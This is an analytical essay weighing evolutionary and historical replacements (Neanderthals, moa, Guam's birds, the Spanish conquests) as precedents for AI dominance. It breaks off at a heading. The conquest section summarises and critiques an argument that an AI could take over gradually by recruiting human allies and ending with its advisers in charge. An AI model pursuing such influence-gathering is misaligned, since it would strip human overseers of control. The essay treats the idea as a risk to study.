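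Recent DNA evidence also makes inbreeding an unlikely main cause. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no sign of recent mating between close relatives in their best genome, from a Neanderthal who lived at Goyet about 45,000 years ago, although Neanderthals in the Altai mountains of Siberia do show it. Harmful variants also did not become significantly more common over time, though with so few good genomes the researchers could have missed a small change. But the geneticist Cosimo Posth, a co-author of Fotiadou's, thinks low genetic diversity left the last Neanderthals less able to survive climatic changes and other disruptions, as he told Live Science for *'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'*. Both he and Bossoms Mesa's team could be right, since a population can have low genetic diversity without harmful variants becoming more common.

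Allee effects, the difficulties that thinly spread people have in finding mates and helpers, did more damage in the simulations. Vaesen and colleagues calculated that even 70,000 Neanderthals would have died out if these difficulties had lengthened the gap between births from 3 years to 3.84. But their formula gives that result only if a population of about 19,600 would have half its normal birth rate. That seems unlikely, because a woman looks for a partner among the bands within reach, and the continent's total population makes little difference to her. The explanation is more plausible for local populations of a few hundred.

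In *Living on the edge*, Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019) asked how small a change could have driven Neanderthals extinct. They simulated 35,000 women in three regional populations, with births and deaths in balance, then lowered the fertility of women aged 18 to 20. They counted the population as extinct once it fell below 5,000.

| Cut in young women's fertility | Runs ending in extinction | Average time to extinction |
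|---|---|---|
| none | 26% | not given |
| 2.7% | 53% | about 11,200 years |
| about 5% | 75% | about 7,100 years |
| 8% | 93% | about 4,800 years |

The model is this sensitive partly because its birth and death rates vary at random but do not respond to crowding, so a decline of 0.02 per cent a year continues. When a real population of hunters shrinks, there is usually more game for each of those who remain, and births recover. Neanderthals lasted 390,000 years, but a population with the top row's 26 per cent chance of extinction in every 10,000 years would have had less than one chance in 100,000 of lasting that long.

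The models show convincingly that Neanderthals were vulnerable to extinction, but like every explanation based on small population size alone, they have difficulty explaining the timing. Neanderthals had been few for a very long time, yet they disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival.

When Degioanni and colleagues simulated a war or an epidemic by reducing adult survival by 10 per cent, the whole Neanderthal population collapsed extremely fast. Such a rapid collapse fits badly with the thousands of years that Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped, although local fighting could still have occurred.

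### Climate

Neanderthals had already lived through several glacial periods. Degioanni, Cabut and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, used 123 fossil sites and reconstructions of past climate to map where Neanderthals could have lived. The share of the study area that was highly suitable rose from 2.2 per cent in the earliest period, 90,000 to 83,000 years ago, to 3.3 per cent in the next, and was 3.5 per cent between 64,000 and 51,000 years ago. So Neanderthals did not go through a long decline in habitat before they died out. But the maps stop 50,000 years ago, so they cannot rule out a later shock to that habitat.

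*Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* covers the later period in Spain and Portugal. In its simulations, severe cold spells substantially reduced Neanderthal numbers but caused extinction only if the population was already fragile.

Climate could still determine which Neanderthals survived. Fotiadou and colleagues compared 59 mitochondrial genomes and found that 20 of the 22 from late Neanderthals belong to one lineage, which began to diversify about 65,000 years ago, probably in southwestern France. Older lineages had almost vanished. Posth thinks groups further north died out as the ice advanced, while one group already living in the southwest survived and later spread across Europe. Living in the right place seems to have been enough for this group to replace other Neanderthals over most of the continent.

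### The newcomers' numbers

Kolodny and Feldman's neutral model explains the timing of the Neanderthals' replacement without any difference in ability. In the model, modern humans replace equally fit Neanderthals through repeated migration from Africa. This steady migration could be due only to a larger population in Africa, or to some advantage that let that population grow large.

A more detailed simulation also suggests that population size mattered. Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (2026) reports that Marco Vidal-Cordasco and two colleagues modelled food supplies across Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago and ran thousands of simulations with different numbers of modern humans. Neanderthals survived in 98 per cent of the runs in which modern humans stayed few, even through severe environmental change. Their risk of extinction rose sharply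 when modern humans multiplied and spread.

In these runs, modern humans could replace Neanderthals without better technology or fighting. Cold periods emptied some districts of Neanderthals, as they always had, but neighbouring bands could no longer resettle those districts because modern humans lived in between. Neanderthal bands that stayed in contact with other bands survived longest.

Burke and colleagues likewise found that the areas best suited to Neanderthals were less well connected than those suited to modern humans. Burke told ScienceAlert that networks between groups "act as a safety net", because people can exchange information and use each other's land in a crisis. This would be a difference in capability if modern humans were better at keeping up distant friendships, but not if their good hunting grounds just happened to lie closer together. However, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues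 read the Belgian and French genomes as evidence that Neanderthal groups in that region were rather well connected.

Vidal-Cordasco's team varied the number of modern humans across scenarios, so the simulations show the effects of large numbers but not their cause. Better clothing or wider cooperation might have produced those numbers, but so might continued arrivals from a more populous homeland. It therefore remains open whether modern humans were numerous because they were more capable.

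### What interbreeding does to "replacement"

Most people with ancestry from outside Africa carry a small percentage of Neanderthal DNA, so some researchers prefer the term "assimilation". The Neanderthal DNA they all share comes from one period of mixing about 45,000 to 49,000 years ago, slightly later than Akey's team estimates. They therefore inherited it from a single mixed population rather than from separate encounters across Europe.

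Geneticists can estimate how recently two populations mixed from the length of the DNA segments that one inherited from the other. A child with one parent from each population inherits unbroken stretches of DNA from both, and recombination shortens these stretches in later generations. After t generations, the average segment is about 100/t centimorgans long (a centimorgan is a unit of distance along a chromosome). That is about 10 centimorgans after ten generations and 1 after a hundred.

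Geneticists now have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived within the last 50,000 years, and none shows recent modern human ancestry. If the two populations had mixed since meeting in Europe, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues expected late Neanderthals to carry several pieces of modern human DNA longer than 1 centimorgan, but the longest they found was 0.41 centimorgans. By contrast, all 13 modern human genomes from Eurasia that are more than 40,000 years old contain Neanderthal DNA, and four of those people had Neanderthal ancestors only 4 to 10 generations back.

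The lack of recent modern human ancestry in the sixteen late Neanderthals sampled is evidence against the idea that repeated small immigrations diluted the Neanderthals away. If modern humans made up 1 per cent of the parents in each Neanderthal generation, the Neanderthal share of ancestry would fall to a half after 69 generations and to a tenth after 229, or about 5,700 years. Late Neanderthals would then have clearly mixed ancestry. The sample is small, and even if one late Neanderthal in six had recent modern human ancestry, a random sample of sixteen would miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time. But dilution large enough to remove a population should have been detected by now.

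One explanation for the one-sided pattern is that the children of mixed couples mostly grew up among modern humans, so their births enlarged the modern human population instead of the Neanderthal one. If 3 in every 100 young Neanderthal women had borne their first children in modern human groups, Neanderthal fertility would have fallen by about the amount that led to extinction in half of the runs by Degioanni and colleagues. The mitochondrial DNA of living people lies outside the Neanderthal range, which is evidence against Neanderthal women having joined modern human groups, although rare maternal lines can easily die out by chance. The genomes would also fit biased mate choice, poorer health among mixed children, or mixing that affected only a few local Neanderthal groups.

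Neanderthals passed on some of their genes but kept no control. Their descendants lived as members of modern human groups, and no Neanderthal community remained to decide how anyone used the land. "Replacement" is accurate for the populations and for dominance, but wrong if it means that the Neanderthal lineage ended completely and modern humans inherited none of its genes.

### Ability and speed

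There is good evidence that the arrival of modern humans helped cause the Neanderthals' disappearance, but much less evidence that superior ability did. Superior ability would explain the outcome, but so would modern humans' larger numbers and their blocking Neanderthals from resettling, and nobody yet knows how much each contributed. This makes the Neanderthals a weaker example for the second species argument, which attributes human dominance mainly to cognitive ability.

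Even if modern humans replaced Neanderthals entirely because of greater ability, the difference could have been slight, because a population growth advantage of a fraction of 1 per cent a year is enough over several thousand years. But the slow pace of the replacement does not prove that the difference was small. Even with an overwhelming advantage, modern humans would have taken a long time to spread across Europe if bands moved only when they needed new hunting grounds.

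The process was sudden only on the scale of the species' whole history. Seven thousand years is less than 2 per cent of the time that Neanderthals had existed, but about 280 human generations. The last stage may have been quicker. Fotiadou and colleagues infer that the effective population began to fall steeply about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago, a fall that still took some 100 generations. Their estimate comes from mitochondrial DNA alone, which records only the maternal line.

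## Other dominant groups that lost their place

The Neanderthals are a single case, and after 40,000 years it is hard to tell why modern humans replaced them. Other dominant groups lost their place more recently or left many more fossils. How useful each case is as a guide to AI depends on how many newcomers there were at first, what advantage they had, how long the replacement took, and whether an outside shock had already weakened the incumbents. If the shock had already removed them, the newcomers' success does not show that they could have driven the incumbents out.

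Few of these incumbents were dominant in the strict sense. Dinosaurs and other large animals used much of the available food and space, but they did not decide which other species survived. Their cases are relevant to whether a newcomer can remove an established group. The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are a closer parallel for how control over land passes from one group to another.

### The largest land animals

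Until about 50,000 years ago, every continent except Antarctica had a variety of very large land animals. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to AD 1000. Plants and small animals lost few species in the same period. Losses of large animals were moderate in Africa and southern Asia and much heavier in the Americas. Australia lost almost all its large animals.

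Researchers have long disagreed over whether humans or the climate caused these extinctions. Svenning and colleagues argue for humans, partly because the dates are so spread out. Most of the Australian losses came 60,000 to 40,000 years ago, while those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Large animals survived on Madagascar until about 1,000 years ago and in New Zealand until about 600 years ago. Earlier ice ages were at least as severe, but large animals did not die out disproportionately during them. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before they died out on both continents.

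Lake mud provides a further check because it preserves the spores of fungi that grow on dung, and fewer spores mean fewer large herbivores. In eastern North America, the spores declined before the sharp cold spell that some researchers blame for the extinctions. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses the genomes of 139 surviving species to reconstruct their past numbers. Ninety-one per cent of these species had also declined, and the declines became widespread between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, which fits the spread of modern humans better than it fits changes in climate.

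Much of the evidence for climate comes from North America. In *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, Broughton and Weitzel (2018) estimated populations from counts of radiocarbon dates, assuming that more dated remains from a period mean more animals or people were alive then. Three of their cases pointed to hunting and five to climate. In *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) reanalysed the same data with a method that allows for uncertainty in the dates, and found that the animals' numbers correlated with climate but not with human numbers. Critics objected that no accurate measure of population exists for North America between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, but Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) stood by the result.

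Even if the result is right, it doesn't rule out hunting. The analysis tests whether large animals became scarcer as people became more numerous, but a few people may have been enough to cause the decline.

Evidence from Madagascar and Australia also makes it harder to defend the simple view that people arrived and soon hunted the large animals to extinction. People were hunting and foraging in northern Madagascar more than 4,000 years ago, but large animal populations in the island's wetter regions did not crash until about 1,000 years ago, according to *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar*. Something besides the presence of hunters must have changed in those 3,000 years. In Australia, *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny* describes evidence on timing so limited that a few well-dated fossils could shift the argument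 in either direction. Archaeologists had also interpreted a cut in a kangaroo's leg bone from Mammoth Cave as a sign of butchery. *Australia's First Peoples* concludes that someone probably made the cut after the bone had fossilised, perhaps while collecting fossils.

The worldwide pattern is strong evidence that humans were a major cause. The climate's contribution in any particular region is less certain. The speed of the losses is also less certain, because they often stretched over thousands of years within one region.

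A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, uses these extinctions as a precedent for AI. It also offers Africa as a reason for hope, because large animals there evolved alongside humans and more of them survived. The post suggests that humans and AI might likewise adapt to each other. But Africa had already lost many of its largest herbivores and carnivores over the preceding two million years, and Svenning and colleagues see emerging evidence that earlier human species were partly responsible. The African survivors may therefore be what remained after a long series of losses, in which case gradual exposure protected only some species.

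### The moa

New Zealand is a much clearer case, because people reached it only about 700 years ago. They found several species of moa, flightless birds, some of them taller than a person. *New Zealand's moa were exterminated by an extremely low-density human population* (2014), a summary from the University of Otago, describes how researchers used 93 radiocarbon dates on eggshell from the earliest settlements to find when people began eating moa, and 270 dates on moa remains from elsewhere to find when the birds died out. People began eating moa some time after a volcanic eruption of about 1314. The birds lasted another 70 to 80 years in the accessible lowlands of eastern South Island, and the last moa anywhere died within about ten years of 1425.

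Starting with about 400 settlers and applying growth rates seen in other populations, the researchers then calculated that there were fewer than 1,500 people at the peak of moa hunting and perhaps 2,500 when the last birds died. This implies growth of about 1.7 per cent a year. The estimate depends more on how long the hunting lasted, which radiocarbon dates fix quite closely, than on the number of founders. Richard Holdaway and colleagues, in *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (2014), put the population at no more than 2,000 before moa disappeared from the habitable parts of eastern South Island, or about one person for every 100 square kilometres.

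So few people could do this because moa bred slowly. Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand's moa* describes them as long-lived birds that produced few offspring and had no experience of so efficient a predator. Some invented round numbers show how much slow breeding matters. Suppose there were 60,000 moa and their numbers could grow by at most 5 per cent a year. If M is the number of moa and H the number that people kill each year, then

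dM/dt = 0.05·M − H

The moa decline if H, the number killed per year, is more than 3,000. A steady population of 1,000 people would reach that level by killing three birds each per year. At 2.9 birds each the moa survive, at 3.1 they die out in about 69 years, and at 4 in about 28. The competition equations also have a threshold, but here the newcomers reach it without being numerous or needing the same food as the incumbents.

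The calculation assumes that people keep killing as many moa even as the birds become scarce. A predator that eats only one kind of prey usually starves before it kills the last of them. But the settlers had seals and other food, so their numbers kept rising while the moa disappeared. They also destroyed the birds' habitat.

No outside shock seems to have weakened the moa before humans arrived. Allentoft, Heller and colleagues (2014) state their conclusion in their title, *Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization*. Morten Allentoft told ScienceNordic that the team could now prove that humans were the only cause of the extinction, which would exclude earlier eruptions, changes in climate and disease. This makes the moa the best case of a tiny population removing a much larger one. The obvious weakness in the comparison with AI is that moa could not recognise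 the danger or organise against it.

Settlers across the Pacific also brought animals, including rats, pigs and dogs, so the newcomer was larger than the number of people suggests. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* estimates that a wave of island extinctions peaked around 1300 at about 160 extinctions per million species per year, some 80 times the normal rate. At that rate, a world with 10,000 bird species would lose about 160 in a century.

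### Introduced species

Animals that people carry to new places can displace incumbents even if nobody intends it. The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam shortly after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. Genetic evidence suggests that ten or fewer snakes founded the population, which may have passed a million by the 1980s. Growing from ten to a million in 35 years requires doubling about every two years.

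By the mid-1980s most of Guam's native forest birds had gone. In *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, Julie Savidge (1987) tested whether the snakes were responsible. She found that birds had disappeared from each part of the island as the snakes spread into it. When she set traps baited with live birds, snakes attacked many of them where wild birds had vanished, but few or none where wild birds were still common. Neighbouring islands without an established snake population kept most of their forest birds. The snakes climb trees and hunt at night, and Guam's birds had evolved without such a predator. Lizards kept the snakes fed after the birds were gone, much as seals helped to feed the settlers of New Zealand.

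Most introductions fail, unlike the snake's on Guam. The ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter (1996) proposed a rule of thumb called the tens rule: roughly one in ten imported species appears in the wild, one in ten of those establishes a lasting population, and one in ten established species becomes a pest. By this rule, about one imported species in a thousand becomes a pest. Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer (2005) found much higher rates for vertebrates that people moved between Europe and North America. About half of the introduced species became established, and about half of those spread widely.

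Both sets of figures probably overstate success, because accidental arrivals that die quickly go unrecorded. But even if each introduction is unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one eventually does can be high. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. If attempts continue, the lack of harm so far is therefore only weak reassurance.

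Tasmania and mainland Australia can be compared in the same way as Guam and its neighbours. Svenning and colleagues note that thylacines (striped, dog-like marsupials) and Tasmanian devils disappeared from the mainland at about the time people brought in dingoes, while both survived in Tasmania. Dingoes never reached Tasmania, so they are a plausible cause of the mainland losses. The comparison is less convincing than the one on Guam because the mainland and Tasmania also differed in other ways, including their human populations and climate.

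### Taking a place or finding it empty

Mammals and dinosaurs lived side by side for well over 100 million years, during which no known mammal grew much bigger than a badger. An asteroid struck 66 million years ago and killed every dinosaur except some of the birds. Tyler Lyson and colleagues (2019) traced the recovery through fossils in Colorado. Soon after the impact, the largest mammals there were about the size of a rat. They were as big as raccoons within 100,000 years, and some weighed around 50 kilograms after 700,000 years.

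Mammals did not need a new advantage over dinosaurs to expand. Their ancestors had been warm-blooded and furry for a very long time without displacing the dinosaurs. In the competition equations, incumbents can keep out a newcomer that would do well in their absence, and this looks like such a case. The rise of mammals is therefore a poor precedent for a newcomer displacing a healthy incumbent, though it shows how quickly a newcomer can expand once the incumbent is gone.

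The asteroid left a layer of debris that shows the order of events. Palaeontologists usually have to infer the order from fossil counts, and they can be misled when one group shrinks while another grows. Brachiopods and bivalves are the standard example. Both are shellfish with two shells, and many bivalves, like brachiopods, filter food from seawater. Brachiopods were far more common on the ancient sea floor, but today there are several hundred species of them and thousands of species of bivalves, such as clams and mussels. Textbooks used to say that bivalves had slowly outcompeted brachiopods.

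Stephen Jay Gould and Bradford Calloway (1980) tested this in *Clams and Brachiopods – Ships That Pass in the Night*. They counted the genera (groups of closely related species) of bivalves and brachiopods in successive periods. If bivalves had been pushing brachiopods out, brachiopods should have done worse when bivalves did better. But the counts tended to rise and fall together, both before and after the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago. That extinction devastated the brachiopods and did much less harm to the bivalves. Gould and Calloway concluded that this single event had changed the relative numbers of the two groups, and that bivalves had not gradually replaced brachiopods.

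A count of genera can rise just because more rock from a period has survived. That would make both groups seem to prosper at once and could hide competition between them. Lee Hsiang Liow and colleagues (2015) allowed for such gaps in the record and reached a different conclusion. They found that higher extinction among bivalves was followed by faster formation of new brachiopod genera, as one would expect if bivalves had been holding brachiopods back. The two results are compatible, since the catastrophe reduced the brachiopods and competition may then have helped keep them from recovering.

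The dog family in North America is a better candidate for displacement by competition. It began there about 40 million years ago and split into three main branches, of which only the one that includes wolves and foxes survives. Cats arrived from Asia much later. *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades* describes a "cat gap" between about 16 and 10 million years ago, when earlier cat-like carnivores had died out and dogs could become the large, purely meat-eating hunters. It also notes that overlap in time is not enough to show competition, because the animals must also have been similar enough in build to hunt the same prey.

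Daniele Silvestro and colleagues (2015), in *The role of clade competition in the diversification of North American canids*, looked for an effect of rivals on the rates at which dog species formed and died out. In simplified form, for a single group of rivals, their model is:

speciation rate = λ0·(1 − g·D)

extinction rate = μ0·(1 + h·D)

D is the number of rival species alive at the time, λ0 and μ0 are the rates without rivals, and g and h measure how much each rival species changes them. If h is 0.05, ten rival species raise the extinction rate by half. If both g and h are zero, the rivals have no effect on either rate, even if one group declined as the other rose.

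The team estimated these effects from the fossils and compared them with the effects of climate and body size. Competition explained the decline of the two lost branches better than climate or body size did. The competitors included cats, other carnivores and the younger branches of the dog family. A statistical link across millions of years is weaker evidence than the results from a trap on Guam, since an unmeasured cause could have favoured one group and harmed the other. But the study tests for an effect that competition should produce, which makes it better evidence than a pair of diverging curves.

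Displacement among these carnivores took millions of years, because the declining groups formed slightly fewer new species and lost slightly more to extinction. Fossil dates can also be too coarse to show quick events. A century of hunting, like that which wiped out the moa, would look instantaneous in rocks 20 million years old, and palaeontologists might not be able to tell which group had declined first.

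### The Spanish conquests

All these incumbents were animals that could not plan a defence. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, looked instead at small groups of people who quickly gained power over large societies. He was responding to the view that an AI system starting with few resources could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined.

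Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Atahualpa had an army of about 40,000 nearby, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. Kokotajlo's remaining example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and by 1513 had seized ports that controlled much of the trade in the Indian Ocean.

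Kokotajlo says the invaders had better technology, but not overwhelmingly better. They had steel, horses and a few slow-firing guns, and many of them died in battle. He thinks they were also more skilled at strategy and diplomacy because of their earlier conquests, while the people they attacked had never dealt with such invaders. He doubts that luck explains three such successes from one corner of Europe within a few decades.

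In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described a military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. The newcomer defeats or wins over one rival at a time, and each success brings allies for the next fight. By his account, local allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. An AI takeover might similarly begin as a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them, and end with the advisers in charge.

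The main objection is that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* describes how smallpox, which the Spanish had brought, killed thousands in Tenochtitlan and badly weakened its army before the city fell. In Peru an epidemic, probably also smallpox, arrived before Pizarro and killed the emperor and his heir. Two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war over the succession. Native Americans had none of the partial immunity that protected Europeans. In tropical Africa, disease killed Europeans instead, and they controlled little of the interior until the late nineteenth century.

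Kokotajlo replies that the invaders were so outnumbered that disease hardly changed the odds. An invader outnumbered 10,000 to one is still outnumbered 1,000 to one after an epidemic kills nine-tenths of its opponents. He adds that Cortés had found important allies and had the Aztec emperor under his control before smallpox struck, and that Albuquerque had no help from disease. For a time he limited his conclusion to periods of chaos and disruption, but he dropped that restriction after reading several histories of the conquests.

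His arithmetic assumes that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people loses nine-tenths of its power. It may lose far more, because commanders die, harvests rot and nobody knows whose orders to follow. The Inca civil war suggests that the deaths of a few leaders can do more harm than the death toll would indicate. But the timing in Mexico is good evidence that Cortés could recruit allies without an epidemic. Albuquerque's success is less comparable, since ships let him hold ports without ruling the countries behind them.

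The role of allies also raises the question of whether the newcomers were a small force. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, Dyck (2024) calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. In one of these books, the historian Stefan Rinke treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among the peoples of Mexico. The Tlaxcalans and others joined the Spanish to bring down an empire they hated. By Kokotajlo's figure, allies made up 98 per cent of the combined force, so a thousand Spaniards would have fought alongside 49,000 allies.

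Kokotajlo can accept all of this, because recruitment is central to his account. That leaves the question of why the Spanish, rather than the Tlaxcalans, ended up in charge. Part of the answer is that the Spanish took control gradually, ruling for years through local lords and existing systems of tribute. In Guatemala the Kaqchikel helped the invaders and then rose against them twice, while Incas held out at Vilcabamba long after Cuzco fell. Meanwhile, more settlers kept arriving from Spain, and epidemics kept reducing the population that might have resisted them. The Tlaxcalans received better treatment than their neighbours, but they still came under the rule of the new empire they had helped to establish.

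Other expeditions failed. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado led an expedition over the Andes into what is now Ecuador. Many of the people he had forced to come with him died in the snow, and by the time he arrived, a rival had already founded Santiago de Quito. Kokotajlo himself guesses that between six and a dozen other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. The well-known conquests are therefore a biased sample, like the successful introductions of animals.

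The conquests support a narrower claim than the one about moa. A small group with a modest advantage can gain control of a divided society by recruiting members of that society, who may be pursuing sensible aims of their own. The conquests provide little evidence that such a group could defeat a united society. They also don't support the view that superior intelligence brings dominance, since both sides were human and the Spanish advantages came from tools, experience and immunity.

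### The cases compared

On Guam and in New Zealand, newcomers that started small still displaced incumbents that had no defence against a new predator. Replacement was much slower in the fossil cases that involve competition, and a catastrophe came first in two of the three fossil replacements. The epidemics in the Americas don't fit either answer to the question about shocks, because they weakened the incumbents in advance but the newcomers brought them.

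| Incumbent and newcomer | Newcomers at first | Main advantage | Time taken | Outside shock first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large land animals and humans | Unknown | Hunting of slow-breeding prey | Often thousands of years in one region | Disputed; the climate was changing in many regions |
| Moa and Polynesian settlers | About 400 people | Hunting and destruction of habitat | About a century | No |
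| Guam's forest birds and the brown tree snake | Probably ten or fewer | Birds had no defence against it | About 40 years | None known |
| Dinosaurs and mammals | Many species, all fairly small | Some survived the impact | Under a million years to reach 50 kg | Yes, an asteroid |
| Brachiopods and bivalves | Fewer genera than the brachiopods | Smaller losses in a mass extinction, then perhaps competition | One catastrophe, with no recovery since | Yes, the end-Permian extinction |
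| Early dog branches and rival carnivores | Unknown | Competition for similar prey | Millions of years | None identified as the main cause |
| Aztec and Inca rulers and the Spanish | 600 men in Mexico, under 200 in Peru | Weapons, experience, allies and immunity | About two years to take each capital, decades to secure control | Epidemics, which the newcomers brought |

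## Whether the human rise was a sudden jump

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees diverged some six or seven million years ago, and today chimpanzees live in whatever forest people have left standing. "The human rise" can mean growth in the brain, in what one person can work out alone, or in what a whole population knows. These grew on different timetables, so a single sudden change may not explain the difference between the two species.

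### A scaled-up primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension, staining the cell nuclei and counting them in small samples. This method gives about 86 billion neurons for the average human brain. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, about 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which planning and language largely depend. That share, 19 per cent, is ordinary for a mammal.

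Herculano-Houzel claims that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so the number of neurons grows more slowly than the brain does. In primates, the number grows roughly in proportion to the brain's mass. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes and have about three times as many neurons as those of gorillas and orangutans. A paper from Herculano-Houzel's group, *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, adds that the ratio of neurons in the human cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is also what one would expect of a primate, so only the total number of neurons is remarkable.

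Evolution therefore seems to have enlarged an existing kind of brain. Cell counts cannot rule out a change in wiring, since the same number of neurons can be connected in different ways. Goriely (2024) also argues, in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, that the familiar figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain, with estimates from 61 to 99 billion. But if the other great apes have about a third of 86 billion, humans have about twice as many even at the lowest estimate.

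Cranial capacity rose from about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus* to between 1,350 and 1,500 in modern humans and Neanderthals over the past 3 million years, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Over 120,000 generations of 25 years each, the increase averaged less than a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation. But growth may not have been steady. Some palaeontologists have argued that brains grew in brief episodes separated by long periods of no change, a pattern called punctuated equilibrium.

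Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tested this with 285 fossil skulls of hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. They separated growth within a species from differences between species. Later members of a species tended to have larger brains for their body size than earlier ones, and this trend was enough to explain the overall increase. The number of times a lineage had split into new species did not predict its brain size. The growth also sped up, from slow in early species such as *Australopithecus africanus* to faster in *Homo sapiens* and fastest in Neanderthals.

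Fossils are hard to date and to assign to species, so the team ran the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, each with different plausible dates, species assignments and family trees. The body size data are weaker because 184 of the 285 skulls had no matching estimate of body mass. The team filled these gaps with values drawn at random from the range known for similar specimens. Another way of filling the gaps gave the same results.

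*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* interprets the skulls differently, accepting that brains enlarged rapidly overall but finding long periods without change, both in single regions and across the Old World. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, was one of the clear exceptions to the trend and made stone tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres. However, the two sides disagree about changes over tens or hundreds of thousands of years. Even a burst ten times faster than the average would have added less than a tenth of a cubic centimetre to brain volume per generation.

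### Techniques too complex for one inventor

Skulls show how large a hominin's brain was but not what the hominin could do. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked instead for when techniques became too complex for one person to invent. They counted the steps hominins took to make stone tools. For comparison, they estimated how many steps a toolmaker can reach without inherited knowledge, based on the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, inexperienced people's attempts to shape stone, and stone flaked at random. ASU News reports the results in *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

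| Period | Steps in making a tool | Compared with toolmaking without cumulative culture |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 | Within the same range |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | Overlapping, and slightly above at the top |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | Well above |

For more than four-fifths of the record, hominins made tools without adding much to the method. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between dated African sites long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost the craft. The basic skill lasted for well over two million years, either because toolmakers kept passing it on or because it was simple enough to reinvent. Reinvention is possible because *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* finds only weak grounds for thinking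 that the earliest toolmakers had to copy techniques from each other.

Cumulative culture began no later than 600,000 years ago and may have begun earlier, since wood, hide and spoken knowledge rarely survive. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that researchers often assume technology grows more complex and then cite evidence of something else, such as a rising number of important scientific discoveries. Paige and Perreault avoid this by measuring complexity directly, although their count depends on where an analyst decides one step ends and the next begins.

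If the date is roughly right, cumulative culture may be older than the split between Neanderthals and modern humans. Both would then have inherited it, so it could not by itself explain why modern humans replaced Neanderthals. The increase was rapid only compared with the preceding 2.7 million years, since 600,000 years is about 24,000 generations.

### A revolution 50,000 years ago

The archaeologist Richard Klein has long argued for a much later break. In his account, people with modern skeletons lived in Africa for more than 100,000 years without behaving like people today. Then, about 50,000 years ago, a genetic change altered the brain, perhaps making full language possible, and people soon began carving figures, wearing ornaments, working bone and spreading across Eurasia.

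Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks (2000) argued against this view in *The revolution that wasn't*. They found many of the supposed signs of modern behaviour in the African record tens of thousands of years before the proposed revolution, including stone blades, pigments, bone tools, fishing and the transport of stone over long distances. The signs appeared at different sites and times, some more than 250,000 years ago. McBrearty and Brooks argued that the revolution looked real because archaeologists knew Europe best. Modern humans arrived in Europe with skills that had built up in Africa, so the European layers change abruptly where one population replaced another.

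Later finds mostly support gradual accumulation. At Olorgesailie in Kenya, people were using pigments and bringing in obsidian from distant sources about 300,000 years ago. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, they were engraving ochre and making shell beads more than 70,000 years ago. Such finds are scarce before 50,000 years ago, and some practices disappear for thousands of years before returning. This patchy record could be evidence of a late revolution, but small populations that sometimes lost skills would also leave one.

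The age of the divisions among living human populations also counts against Klein's genetic explanation. Geneticists generally put the oldest divisions at more than 200,000 years ago, and all these populations have full language. A mutation that arose 50,000 years ago would have had to spread through all of them afterwards. This could have happened, because the populations never stopped mixing completely, but it is simpler to suppose that their common ancestors already had the capacity for language.

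### Children and apes

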